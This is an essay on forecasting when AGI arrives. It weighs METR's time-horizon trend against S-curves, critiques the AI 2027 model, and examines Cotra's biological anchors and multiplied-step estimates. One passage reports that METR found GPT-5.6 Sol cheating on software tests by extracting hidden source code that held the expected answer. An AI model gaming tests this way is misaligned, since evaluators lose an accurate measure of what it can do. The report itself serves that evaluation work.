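On 8 May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. If the trend continues from that day, the horizon will reach one work-month in March 2027, July 2027 or April 2028. The choice of models and tasks alone can move that date by more than a year.

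METR's measurements also become unreliable at roughly sixteen hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes, and only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports. Even below that level the estimates are rough. Timothy B. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers 3.7 doublings, or sixteen months of progress at 131 days per doubling. Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration early in 2026 might be a statistical artefact.

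OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem. METR (2026) found that the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimates of the model's time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to over 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating, and it didn't consider any of these estimates reliable.

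Two re-analyses tested the trend itself. METR's calculation treats each human completion time as exact, even if it comes from one or two attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in those times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error of that size would move the date of any milestone by about 1.2 doublings, or five months at 131 days each. The doubling time might still be wrong if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test without more data.

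The other re-analysis matters more for deciding what counts as a steady trend. METR assumes that multiplying a task's human time by ten always makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped this assumption and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. By Lee's figures, the best horizon rose from 4 to 40 minutes between March 2023 and December 2024, mostly within the 2-to-30-minute range. Over the next fourteen months it rose from 40 minutes to 12 hours, all above that range. The acceleration since 2024 therefore looks larger if progress is measured by difficulty for AI instead of human time.

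METR has since moved towards other kinds of task. In September 2026, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an updated assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

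### Exponential growth or the start of an S-curve?

An exponential curve has two adjustable numbers, a starting level and a growth rate. An S-curve has a third, the ceiling at which growth stops. If the exponential has reached a horizon of *E* by some date, an S-curve with the same early growth and a much higher ceiling *K* has reached about

S = E / (1 + E/K)

While the exponential's value, E, is small compared with the ceiling, K, the exponential and the S-curve are almost the same. Suppose the ceiling is 160 hours. When the exponential reaches 16 hours, the S-curve is at 14.5 hours, a difference too small to detect with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. Yet the exponential reaches a work-month 3.4 doublings later, while the S-curve never does because its ceiling is below a work-month.

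METR fits an exponential because it has seen no sign of slowing. It also warns that small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings when an S-curve is fitted to only its early part. That is a good reason not to publish an estimate of the ceiling, but the data would look much the same if there were a ceiling at 160 hours.

So the forecast depends on how much to favour the simpler curve, which is probably not very much. Suppose someone starts with equal credence in an exponential that never slows and in an S-curve, and thinks the S-curve's ceiling is equally likely to lie in any of 20 successive doublings, from one minute up to about 17,500 hours. (This applies the principle of indifference to doublings; someone else might apply it to hours.) A horizon of 16 hours rules out about half of those ceilings. The other half fit the data as well as the exponential does, so credence in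 the S-curve falls only from a half to a third. About a third of the remaining ceilings lie below a work-month, so the chance that the trend stalls before reaching a work-month is about 11%. For someone who started with 90% credence in the S-curve, because nothing grows for ever, that chance would be about 27%.

These figures come from curves alone, but people usually know something about what produces the growth. The post *METR Time Horizons* put growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027 because companies had been rapidly increasing the share of computing power spent on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), and a share can't keep growing for long. It still gave a median estimate of three years until AGI.

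Some evidence also points to a cause that would make the trend accelerate. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI helping with the research and was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused it. But outsiders can't check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

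The choice of data also matters. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued as before. He thinks this argument is untenable once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

An exponential is the simplest description of the trend in task lengths, but that trend results from spending, chips, researchers and AI assistance. If Huemer is right that a forecaster should assign probabilities to causes before effects, a preference for simplicity should apply to theories about those inputs. A simple theory in which funding runs out in 2028 implies slower growth in task lengths, without any special assumption about task lengths themselves.

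### The faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*

One of the forecasts behind the *AI 2027* scenario relied on a curve that grows faster than an exponential. It estimated when AI companies would have a "superhuman coder", which could do an AI researcher's coding work 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The forecasters started from an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes and calculated when AI would reach the horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need. Eli Lifland set this threshold at ten years of work and Nikola Jurkovic at a month and a half. Each gave about 40% probability to an ordinary exponential and about 40% to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

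In mid-2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of the model and its code. He found no strong evidence or argument for the faster-than-exponential curve, and he worked out what the 10% rule implies. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, all the later ones together take a limited time, because

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting level. Another reader changed the starting horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still 2026.

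The table gives the months needed to reach each forecaster's threshold, excluding the model's further speed-up from AI helping with research.

| Curve | To 1.5 months of work | To ten years of work | To an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 45 | 73 | Never |
| Each doubling 5% shorter | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 29 | 37 | 45 |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times as demanding as Jurkovic's. This adds more than two years on the exponential but only about eight months on the curve where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The result therefore depends mostly on how quickly doublings shorten, and the original model fixed that rate at 10% without allowing for uncertainty.

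The forecasters gave several reasons for a curve of this kind. One was that companies had started releasing models sooner after finishing them. The critic replied that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and Lifland agreed to remove the argument. Another was that going from one-month tasks to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day tasks to two-day tasks. That seems plausible for people, but the critic doubted it for language models, which have far fewer examples of year-long projects to learn from. The forecasters also cited the recent speed-up in METR's data, which could have been a one-time gain from a new training method. Finally, they argued that an AI better than humans at tasks of any length has an infinite horizon, so the curve must eventually exceed any exponential. That seems right, but it might not happen for decades.

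A second critic argued that the model counted the same evidence twice. If AI already speeds up research, that could explain why horizons had begun doubling faster. The forecasters used the faster doubling to justify a curve that accelerates by itself, then added a research speed-up. One of them replied that these were separate processes and both belonged in the model. They may be separate, but a single observed speed-up can't fully support both.

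Lifland had read the physicist's critique before publication and accepted some of its points. In a revised model, he treated the rate at which doublings shorten as uncertain. In the debate that followed, the forecasters conceded that the model could have been more rigorous. They defended publishing it, arguing that any AGI forecast needs some intuitive estimates and that a model at least lets people see them. They also asked what curve the critics would prefer. This is a reasonable defence of publishing a model, but it doesn't support the 10%.

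By August 2025 there was some evidence about the curve. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted METR's results for GPT-5, whose 80% horizon was 25 minutes. Another commenter noted that the faster-than-exponential line in *AI 2027* reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of that year. Lee's figures imply a 50% horizon of about six hours for the best model in December 2025. GPT-5's 80% horizon was between a fifth and a sixth of its 50% horizon. At the same ratio, the December model's 80% horizon would have been about an hour, so the line was probably too steep.

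That doesn't rule out a gentler acceleration, which METR's findings at Anthropic seem to support. Those findings were the forecasters' main reason for bringing their dates forward in November 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, also thought the new evidence pointed towards shorter timelines, but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%. He warned that small changes in the rate of acceleration can change the date dramatically.

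### Who has to justify what?

Many disputes about these curves become disputes about the burden of proof. In one online exchange, a participant who expects AGI fairly soon cited Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He said that predicting in 1995 that the doubling would continue would have been confident in some sense, but that someone who expected it to stop would have had more to prove.

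The other participant, who put the chance of AGI within five or ten years at about 5%, replied that physics does set an end to Moore's law. Transistors can't be smaller than atoms, and anyone can estimate roughly when they will reach that limit. He also thought the burden of proof lay with people whose timelines had become much shorter. Someone who gives an 80% chance that AGI is more than fifteen years away, and five years later gives a 50% chance that it is less than ten years away, must have ruled out hypotheses that accounted for at least 60 of the original 80 percentage points. He wanted to know which observations had ruled them out.

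This person's odds went from 1:4 to even. To justify that, they needed evidence at least four times as likely if AGI was coming soon than if it wasn't, which is substantial but not extraordinary. The first participant said he had already given evidence that AI agents could do almost all the mental work that people spend their time on, or were a few doublings of METR's time horizon away from doing it. The second asked why that would mean researchers had the ideas needed to automate scientific discovery.

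In a separate debate about reactions to METR's paper, one participant argued that AI research had taken machines from being unable to talk to writing programs and giving advice in about five years. He said that, without further evidence, people should expect this progress to continue, and anyone who disagrees should explain why. He expected the trend to curve upwards as AI began doing more of the research. His opponent called this circular, because AI tools that speed up trial and error bring AGI closer only if trial and error leads to AGI. He added that if the tools were already useful, METR's chart should show it. The first participant replied that they were not useful enough yet. METR's 2026 findings suggest that they now are, but the findings don't resolve the circularity objection, because faster research of the current kind may still miss the ideas that AGI needs.

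A forecaster can give a probability both to the trend continuing and to it breaking, so forecasting doesn't need a burden of proof the way a court does when it must reach a verdict on inconclusive evidence. The right probability depends on how far ahead the forecast goes. METR's trend has lasted about seven years, since 2019. Gott's rule gives it an 85% chance of lasting another 440 days, enough to reach a work-month at the middle doubling time, but only a 41% chance of lasting another ten years. The rule probably overstates these chances, since people chose to talk about this trend because it had already lasted. Still, people who expect the trend to break within the next year or two need a stronger argument than those who don't, while the reverse is true over a decade.

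### Are longer tasks a step towards AGI?

Even a trend that is certain to continue helps forecast AGI only if it leads to AGI. METR says that a horizon of eight hours would not let AI automate every job. The human completion times it uses to measure horizons resemble those of a new hire or a freelance contractor, who takes longer than someone familiar with the project. Horizons also vary greatly between fields, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. METR found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

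The November update provides more evidence of this gap. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks are closer than debugging is to choosing a research direction and to what Benson-Tilsen thinks current systems lack.

The choice of tasks may affect how fast measured horizons grow, as well as how long they are. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the models of the time. Most were cybersecurity and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies were deliberately training their models to do. Getting one or two more right could raise a model's horizon considerably. The companies probably had more important reasons for this training than improving their place on the chart,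 but it could still make horizons grow faster on these tasks than on other tasks people do.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that agents' estimated success rate on real research tasks that take people two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data of this kind that extrapolations of METR's chart greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He says that, at an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly from June to October than those extrapolations predict.

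A rough fit of METR's kind of curve to OpenAI's four percentages suggests he is right about the level, but that the growth depends on the success rate. The 50% horizon is about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October. The October figure is far below 16 hours, but the rise implies a doubling every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, which implies a doubling roughly every year and a half. Each month's curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% figures are extrapolated well below the shortest tasks in the data. METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80% on its own tasks, so the two trends may differ only on messier work.

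Other measures give slower trends still. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tested models on 43 benchmarks without letting them write out their reasoning. The best model could answer, with 50% reliability, questions that take people about three minutes. This horizon had doubled about once a year since 2019, and at that rate it would take nearly twelve years to reach a work-month. The trend is a poor forecast of AGI, which could write out its reasoning, but it is as steady an exponential as METR's.

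Someone who extends one of these lines therefore needs a reason to think that it tracks what AGI requires better than the others do. METR's trend is good evidence for forecasting an automated coder, because METR's tasks are fairly close to the work an automated coder would do. To use the trend to forecast AGI in Benson-Tilsen's sense, they need a reason to think that systems which can do month-long software projects will also find new ideas, or help people find them much faster. Task lengths can't establish that, since no task in METR's suite requires an idea that nobody has had before.

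## Can a forecast be built by averaging many models or multiplying many steps?

Some forecasters are unsure how hard AGI is to build, so they weight several possibilities and average the results. Others list the steps needed to reach it, estimate a probability for each and multiply them. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, averaged six guesses about how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI system, and got a 50% chance of one by about 2050. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, multiplied ten probabilities and got 0.4%.

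### Cotra's biological anchors

Cotra estimated when a company could afford to train a "transformative" model, one whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. As Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains, she separately estimated how much computation the training would take with 2020 methods and when someone could pay for it. Nobody had trained such a model, so she used comparisons from biology, which she called *biological anchors*.

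The *lifetime* anchor is the computation a human brain performs while growing up. At roughly 10^15 operations a second for 10^9 seconds, that comes to 10^24. Cotra's median for this anchor was much higher, at 10^28, partly because the things people build are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. The *evolution* anchor covers every animal since the first neurons. About 10^20 animals at a time, each doing 10^5 operations a second for 10^16 seconds, make 10^41. (This treats every animal as a nematode worm.)

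The three *neural-network* anchors assume a network that takes about as much computation to run as a brain. They differ in the *horizon*, which is how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the network has helped. Under the *genome* anchor, the network has only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, but the horizon is years long.

| Anchor | Median computation for training | Weight |
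|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10^32 | 20% |
| Genome | 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of minutes to days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of weeks to decades | 10^37 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| All of these are far too low | Higher | 10% |

The blogger Scott Alexander lists these weights in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Epoch AI gives 15% to the shortest horizon and 20% to the longest, which makes little difference.

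A simplified calculation for the middle neural-network anchor shows how Cotra got from computation to dates. A dollar bought about 10^17 operations in 2020, and she expected the price to halve every 2.5 years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, and budgets to double every two years after that. She also expected better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years. By 2025, a billion dollars would buy 4 × 10^26 operations, and better algorithms would make those operations worth about 1.6 × 10^27. The anchor requires 3 × 10^34, which is about 24 doublings more. Budgets, prices and algorithms together add 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.3 doublings a year, so someone could afford the training run in about 2044.

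Cotra's full model also capped spending at 1% of the largest country's economy and had other trends level off. Its average over all the anchors gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) recalled her original estimate as about 15% by 2036, with a median of about 2050. She moved the median to 2040, mostly because of further thought and conversation rather than events.

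### Anchors that few people believe literally

Cotra didn't expect anyone to repeat evolution on a computer. She treated the evolution anchor as a loose upper limit and thought the lifetime anchor was probably much too low. Together, these two have a sixth of the weight shared among the six anchors, but they produce about 70% of the variance in the six medians, measured in powers of ten. Without them, the standard deviation falls from 3.1 powers of ten to 1.8, while the average moves by less than half a power of ten.

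The extreme anchors have fairly little effect on the median, but they do affect the chance of very early or very late dates. Companies can afford the smallest training runs first, so the early dates depend heavily on the lifetime anchor and the shortest horizon. Raising the weight on the lifetime anchor from 5% to 10% would barely change the median, but could add up to five percentage points to the chance of transformative AI within a few years. Anyone using the report to argue about short timelines is therefore relying on how it weights the lifetime anchor, which is one of its least certain judgements.

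David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in 2020, thought Cotra shouldn't have averaged the anchors. *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* reports his argument that they all measure the same quantity, so she should multiply their probability distributions together and rescale the result. Suppose one method puts the requirement at 10^30 and another at 10^36, each with a standard deviation of one power of ten. Averaging gives two separate peaks with very little probability at 10^33, while multiplying gives a single narrow peak there.

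Several readers replied that the anchors are rival hypotheses, which seems right. If AI needs a horizon of either minutes or years, and nobody knows which, a value in the middle could be the least likely answer. By contrast, when two surveyors measure the same mountain, a height between their results may well be the best estimate.

A reviewer of *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post in which Cotra released her work, warned against a cruder kind of averaging, in which people get one date from her model and another from the growth of the world economy, then settle on the midpoint. He would rather they adjust her model to include whatever they think it leaves out. For example, someone who thinks data is scarcer than computing power can raise the training requirement and replace the trend in algorithms with a trend in data collection. People can then argue about the reason for a later date,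 which the midpoint hides.

### Are brains relevant to how people build AI?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the anchors themselves in a December 2021 essay. He pointed out that a brain uses about 20 watts, but nobody would predict AGI for the year when computers could draw 20 watts, because everyone knows that brains and computers use energy very differently. He saw no reason to expect them to use computation more similarly.

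He also cited a precedent. In 1988 the AI scientist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010 by comparing computers' processing power with the brain's. Computers reached the projected power two years earlier than Moravec expected, but human-level AI did not follow. Alexander illustrated the objection with an imaginary Victorian scientist who knows that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too once they are as big as the Moon. If the scientist starts with a 200-metre ship in 1858, assumes that ship length doubles every 18 years, and uses a poor estimate of the Moon's size, he can predict spaceships for 2052.

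Yudkowsky also objected that Cotra treated better algorithms as steadily reducing a known computation requirement. If that were right, he argued, researchers in 2021 should have been able to match any deep learning result with 2006 methods and about fifty times as much computation. He expected AGI to come from a method that uses computation in a quite different way.

Defenders of the anchors replied that new methods often matter because they let researchers use more computation. Old methods stop improving beyond a certain size. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped Cotra with the report, described a comparison of chess programs. With modern software, someone could have won the 1995 computer championship using about a fiftieth of the winner's computation. Modern hardware would have cut the cost more than a thousandfold. But no practical amount of hardware would bring the 1995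 software up to the standard of 2015. How much of the progress is due to algorithms therefore depends on the target level of performance.

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of the biological anchors method. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he defended it as a way to set bounds on timelines. Evolution produced general intelligence without any understanding of the problem, so people who understand something about it should need less computation than evolution did.

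Even this limit is less certain than it seems. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* points out that 10^41 operations covers the computation in animals' brains but not the world they lived in. Rerunning evolution would require simulating that world too, which would take far more computing resources than storing text or running an Atari game. And a limit on computation implies a limit on time only if computing power keeps growing. A rough bound is still better than none, because it gives people who believe AGI needs vastly more computation a specific claim to dispute. But it can't justify forecasting AGI in a particular decade, which is what many people used Cotra's median to do.

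### The input that proved wrong

Alexander returned to the report in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*. By then he thought a date in the 2050s was no longer plausible, although Cotra had been right that AI would improve mainly through more computation. He relied on a comparison by John Crox, who had checked the growth rates that Cotra and Tom Davidson expected against figures from Epoch AI. (Davidson had extended Cotra's model in 2023 to include AI speeding up AI research.)

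The important quantity is *effective computation*, the computation used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow about 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the error was in algorithms, which they expected to improve by 30% a year and which improved by 200%. Alexander describes the distance from the systems of 2020 to AGI as about twelve powers of ten, so the effect of each correction is easy to work out:

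| Growth in computation | Growth from algorithms | Effective growth per year | Years to cover twelve powers of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | As expected | 3.6-fold | 22 |
| As measured | As expected | 4.7-fold | 18 |
| As expected | As measured | 8.3-fold | 13 |
| As measured | As measured | 10.7-fold | 12 |

Crox's more careful rerun of Davidson's model, with Epoch AI's numbers, put AGI in 2030.

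Cotra based her figure for algorithmic progress on the image-recognition study that Davidson also used. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve quickly on a narrow task with a clear score. Later work found that the apparent speed of progress varies about tenfold with the difficulty of the task. The task in that image-recognition study, matching an image program from 2012, is easy. Cotra warned that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

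Averaging the anchors couldn't correct this mistake, because they all relied on similar forecasts of growth, and averaging only reduces errors that point in different directions. For the same reason, the fact that four of the six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050 was weak confirmation. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organization Apollo Research, had criticized the model for using single values for its growth rates instead of ranges. Cotra spread her credence over thirteen powers of ten in required computation, which made the forecast look very uncertain, but her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now favour.

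Alexander himself had missed the problem in 2022, when he tested the forecast by changing the weights and several trends together. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. He assumed faster algorithmic progress, but this was outweighed by his assumptions of smaller budgets and slower falls in price. Changing one input at a time would have better shown how much each mattered.

A reader of the 2026 article suspected that a better figure for algorithmic progress would not have helped, because Cotra would have adjusted something else until the date sounded reasonable. Alexander replied that Cotra had only one good study to draw on, which left her little room to adjust that figure. It is too early to call her median wrong, since AGI might still take until 2050. For now, Alexander can show that one of her growth rates was badly off, and that correcting it brings her method close to other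 forecasters' estimates.

### Ten steps and 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper for an Open Philanthropy contest on the probability of AGI by 2043. The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks, at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders took this to include physical work and to require that such systems already be in large-scale use. They estimated the probability of each step assuming the earlier ones had succeeded.

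| Step, by 2043 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI systems can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running them costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| People invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
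| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't | 95% | 0.40% |

Most of the steps look quite likely on their own, but the product of their probabilities is tiny. For the product to reach 10%, the ten probabilities would have to average about 79%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that any method that multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", and ask whether their method is fair.

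### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky calls the misuse of this method the *multiple-stage fallacy*. His best-known example is Nate Silver's August 2015 forecast, which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver imagined six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance of surviving each. But a candidate who survived the first three would probably be stronger than Silver had thought, so his chance of surviving the fourth should have been higher than 50%.

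Multiplication itself is not the fallacy. For any three events,

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

and the rule extends to any number of steps. The mistake is to use the ordinary probability of B where the rule requires its probability given A. People also tend to list steps that AGI could do without, and to avoid writing 97% even when they should.

Conditioning can make an enormous difference. Ten independent steps at 60% each give 0.6^10, or 0.6%. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that AGI is fairly easy, in which case every step is 95% likely, and a 70% chance that it is hard, in which case every step is 45% likely. Each step still has an average probability of 60%, because 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.45 = 0.6. But the chance that all ten succeed is

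0.3 × 0.95^10 + 0.7 × 0.45^10 = 0.18

or 18%, thirty times as high. Almost all of it comes from the easy case. Each success is evidence that AGI is easy, so the correct conditional probability rises from 60% for the first step to 69% for the second, 92% for the sixth and 95% for the tenth. A forecaster who wrote 60% in every row would have estimated each step correctly and still got the wrong answer.

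Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say that they avoided this mistake. They expect a world on its way to AGI to build chip factories and power stations far faster than today's world would, and their 46% for that step is substantially higher than it would be if they didn't assume the earlier steps had succeeded. Correct conditioning can also lower a forecast, because earlier successes make some steps less likely to succeed. If AGI seems close, governments have more reason to regulate it, and a country that is falling behind has more reason to start a war.

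This is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the paper only because it multiplies ten numbers, but it doesn't show that 46% is high enough. When people have to imagine several surprising successes in a row, they often adjust their estimates in the right direction but by far too little.

### Objections to single steps

In the online discussion of the paper, a critic asked what the 60% for algorithms meant. The authors answered that it was the chance of having algorithms that can learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of time and computation. But the next two steps, which are assigned 40% and 16%, are also about learning time and the cost of computation. Unless those two probabilities fully allow for what the first step already assumes, the paper counts some of the same difficulties twice.

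The critic also doubted that learning speed was much of an obstacle. People learn most physical skills from scratch within ten years, and a company can run thousands of copies of an AI system in parallel. The authors replied that if AGI arrived in 2038, only about four years would remain to train it for everything else. They thought real-world feedback would be the bottleneck. Self-driving cars had learned more slowly than human teenagers, despite huge fleets and budgets, because simulations of traffic are imperfect and real mistakes are expensive.

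The step with the lowest probability, the $25 hourly cost, depends on how much computation a brain performs. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated 10^20 to 10^21 operations a second. Cotra had relied on a report by Joe Carlsmith that gave 10^13 to 10^17, so even the closest ends of the two ranges differ by a factor of a thousand. The critic argued that if the higher figure were a good guide, matching human vision should take software millions of times more computation than it does. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders allowed for large errors, giving an 80% chance that AGI's needs are within a factor of 10,000 of the brain's. Raising this step from 16% to 60% would bring the overall probability to only 1.5%, so the paper's conclusion doesn't depend on this estimate alone.

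The paper's estimate depends much more on how AGI is defined. Robots, a low hourly cost and mass production all matter for replacing most human labour, but the first AGI that can do nearly all intellectual work might need none of them. Removing those three steps and keeping the other numbers gives a probability of 9%. This is very rough, because the later probabilities are conditional on the removed steps having succeeded. Still, someone could accept the paper's estimates for algorithms, learning speed and derailment, and put the probability of AGI in this weaker sense at more than twenty times the headline figure.

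The critic's most general complaint was that success in one area can make up for failure in another. For example, an algorithm that needs a tenth of the computation also needs far fewer chips and power stations. If five independent quantities each have an even chance of being above average, all five will be above average only 1 time in 32, but their total will be above average half the time. The authors answered that conditional probabilities account for this. That works for quantities that move together, but not for a step that turns out to be unnecessary. If each of the five technical steps has a 20% chance of being avoidable, the 60% steps become 68% and the 16% step becomes 33%. The overall result then rises from 0.4% to 1.7%, which is still low but no longer "less than 1%".

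### Many routes to AGI

People who expect AGI soon sometimes use the same arithmetic to argue that it is likely. AGI could come from larger models, from a new training method, from AI systems that do AI research, or from an idea nobody has had yet. If there are ten such routes and each has a 10% chance of working within ten years, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

Yudkowsky argued along these lines against Cotra's median, saying that either deep learning would produce AGI fairly quickly, or it would be so slow that researchers would find something better before the 2050s. In his 2021 essay he imagined Open Philanthropy replying that the need for a new method could just as easily delay AGI, since the right insight might take decades or the method might need even more computation. Alexander judged in 2026 that Yudkowsky had been basically right, because deep learning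 had advanced so quickly. But the success of one route is little evidence of how many others there were.

Shared obstacles weaken this argument for the same reason that shared causes strengthen a chain of steps. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AGI is within reach, in which case each of the ten routes has a 46% chance of working, and an 80% chance that it isn't, in which case each has 1%. Every route still averages 10%. The chance that at least one works is now

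0.2 × (1 − 0.54^10) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.99^10) = 0.28

or 28% instead of 65%. In the difficult case, the routes mostly fail together.

The missing ideas that Benson-Tilsen describes would be an obstacle of this kind. If general intelligence needs ideas that nobody has, then larger models, new training methods and automated researchers may all fail without them. A collapse in funding or a shortage of chips would also slow most of the routes at once. Someone who lists ten routes should therefore ask what would make the second fail if the first had already failed. A route that needs different people, hardware and ideas adds much more to the total than another way of training the same kind of network.

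### Dividing the list differently

Correct probabilities give the same answer however a forecaster divides the forecast into steps or routes. A step with a 60% chance is equivalent to two smaller steps at about 77% each. If the forecaster splits the step but gives each half 60%, because that still feels about right, the combined chance falls to 36% without any new information. Splitting one 10% route into two and giving each 10% raises the total just as arbitrarily.

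An average can fail this test too. If Cotra's six anchors got equal weight, the lifetime anchor would get 17%. Counting the three neural-network anchors as one would raise that to 25%. The average requirement would stay near 10^34 either way, but the chance that AI needs no more computation than the lifetime anchor would change considerably. Cotra instead weighted the anchors by how plausible she judged each to be, so her 5% for the lifetime anchor is only as reliable as that judgement.

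A forecaster can check a chain of steps by estimating a group of them directly and comparing the answer with the product. In Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast, the probabilities for the three steps about running costs, robots and mass production multiply to 4.4%. Suppose someone agrees with all three but, when asked directly, gives a 25% chance that industry will manage to supply cheap AI workers by 2043 once the algorithms exist and can learn quickly. At least one of their four estimates must then be wrong. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders noticed a similar conflict, describing their final result as much lower than their intuition would have suggested, and they trusted the product. That is reasonable if they know more about chips and robots than about AGI as a whole, but a small error repeated over ten steps could produce the same conflict.

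## How strongly does recent AI progress favour short timelines?

Moving from Davidson's 1.3% chance of AGI within five years to Demski's 30% requires evidence that is about 32 times as likely if AGI is near as if it is far off. AI has improved enormously since Davidson wrote, but an improvement is evidence about timelines only if it was more likely under one of these hypotheses than the other.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in 2025, uses a language model to propose changes to a program, tests each new version automatically and keeps the best ones. It found new ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications. A reader asked why Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Demski hadn't mentioned it in their dialogue. Benson-Tilsen replied that he would expect many gains on problems where a program can grind through symbols, and Demski said that language models can obviously make brute-force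 search more efficient. The discoveries were new to mathematicians but gave neither man a reason to change his forecast.

### Demski's case

Demski's most obvious evidence is that people can now talk to computers. Earlier AI systems each did one thing, such as play chess or look for something specific in an X-ray. He said a very large gap would separate language models from these systems on any scale from narrow to general. He also saw a long history of accelerating progress. He admitted that most apparent exponentials turn out to be S-curves, but said new S-curves have kept appearing so far.

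Changes in training method also shortened his timelines. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, he concluded that AI companies could find another approach once making the same kind of model larger was no longer worthwhile.

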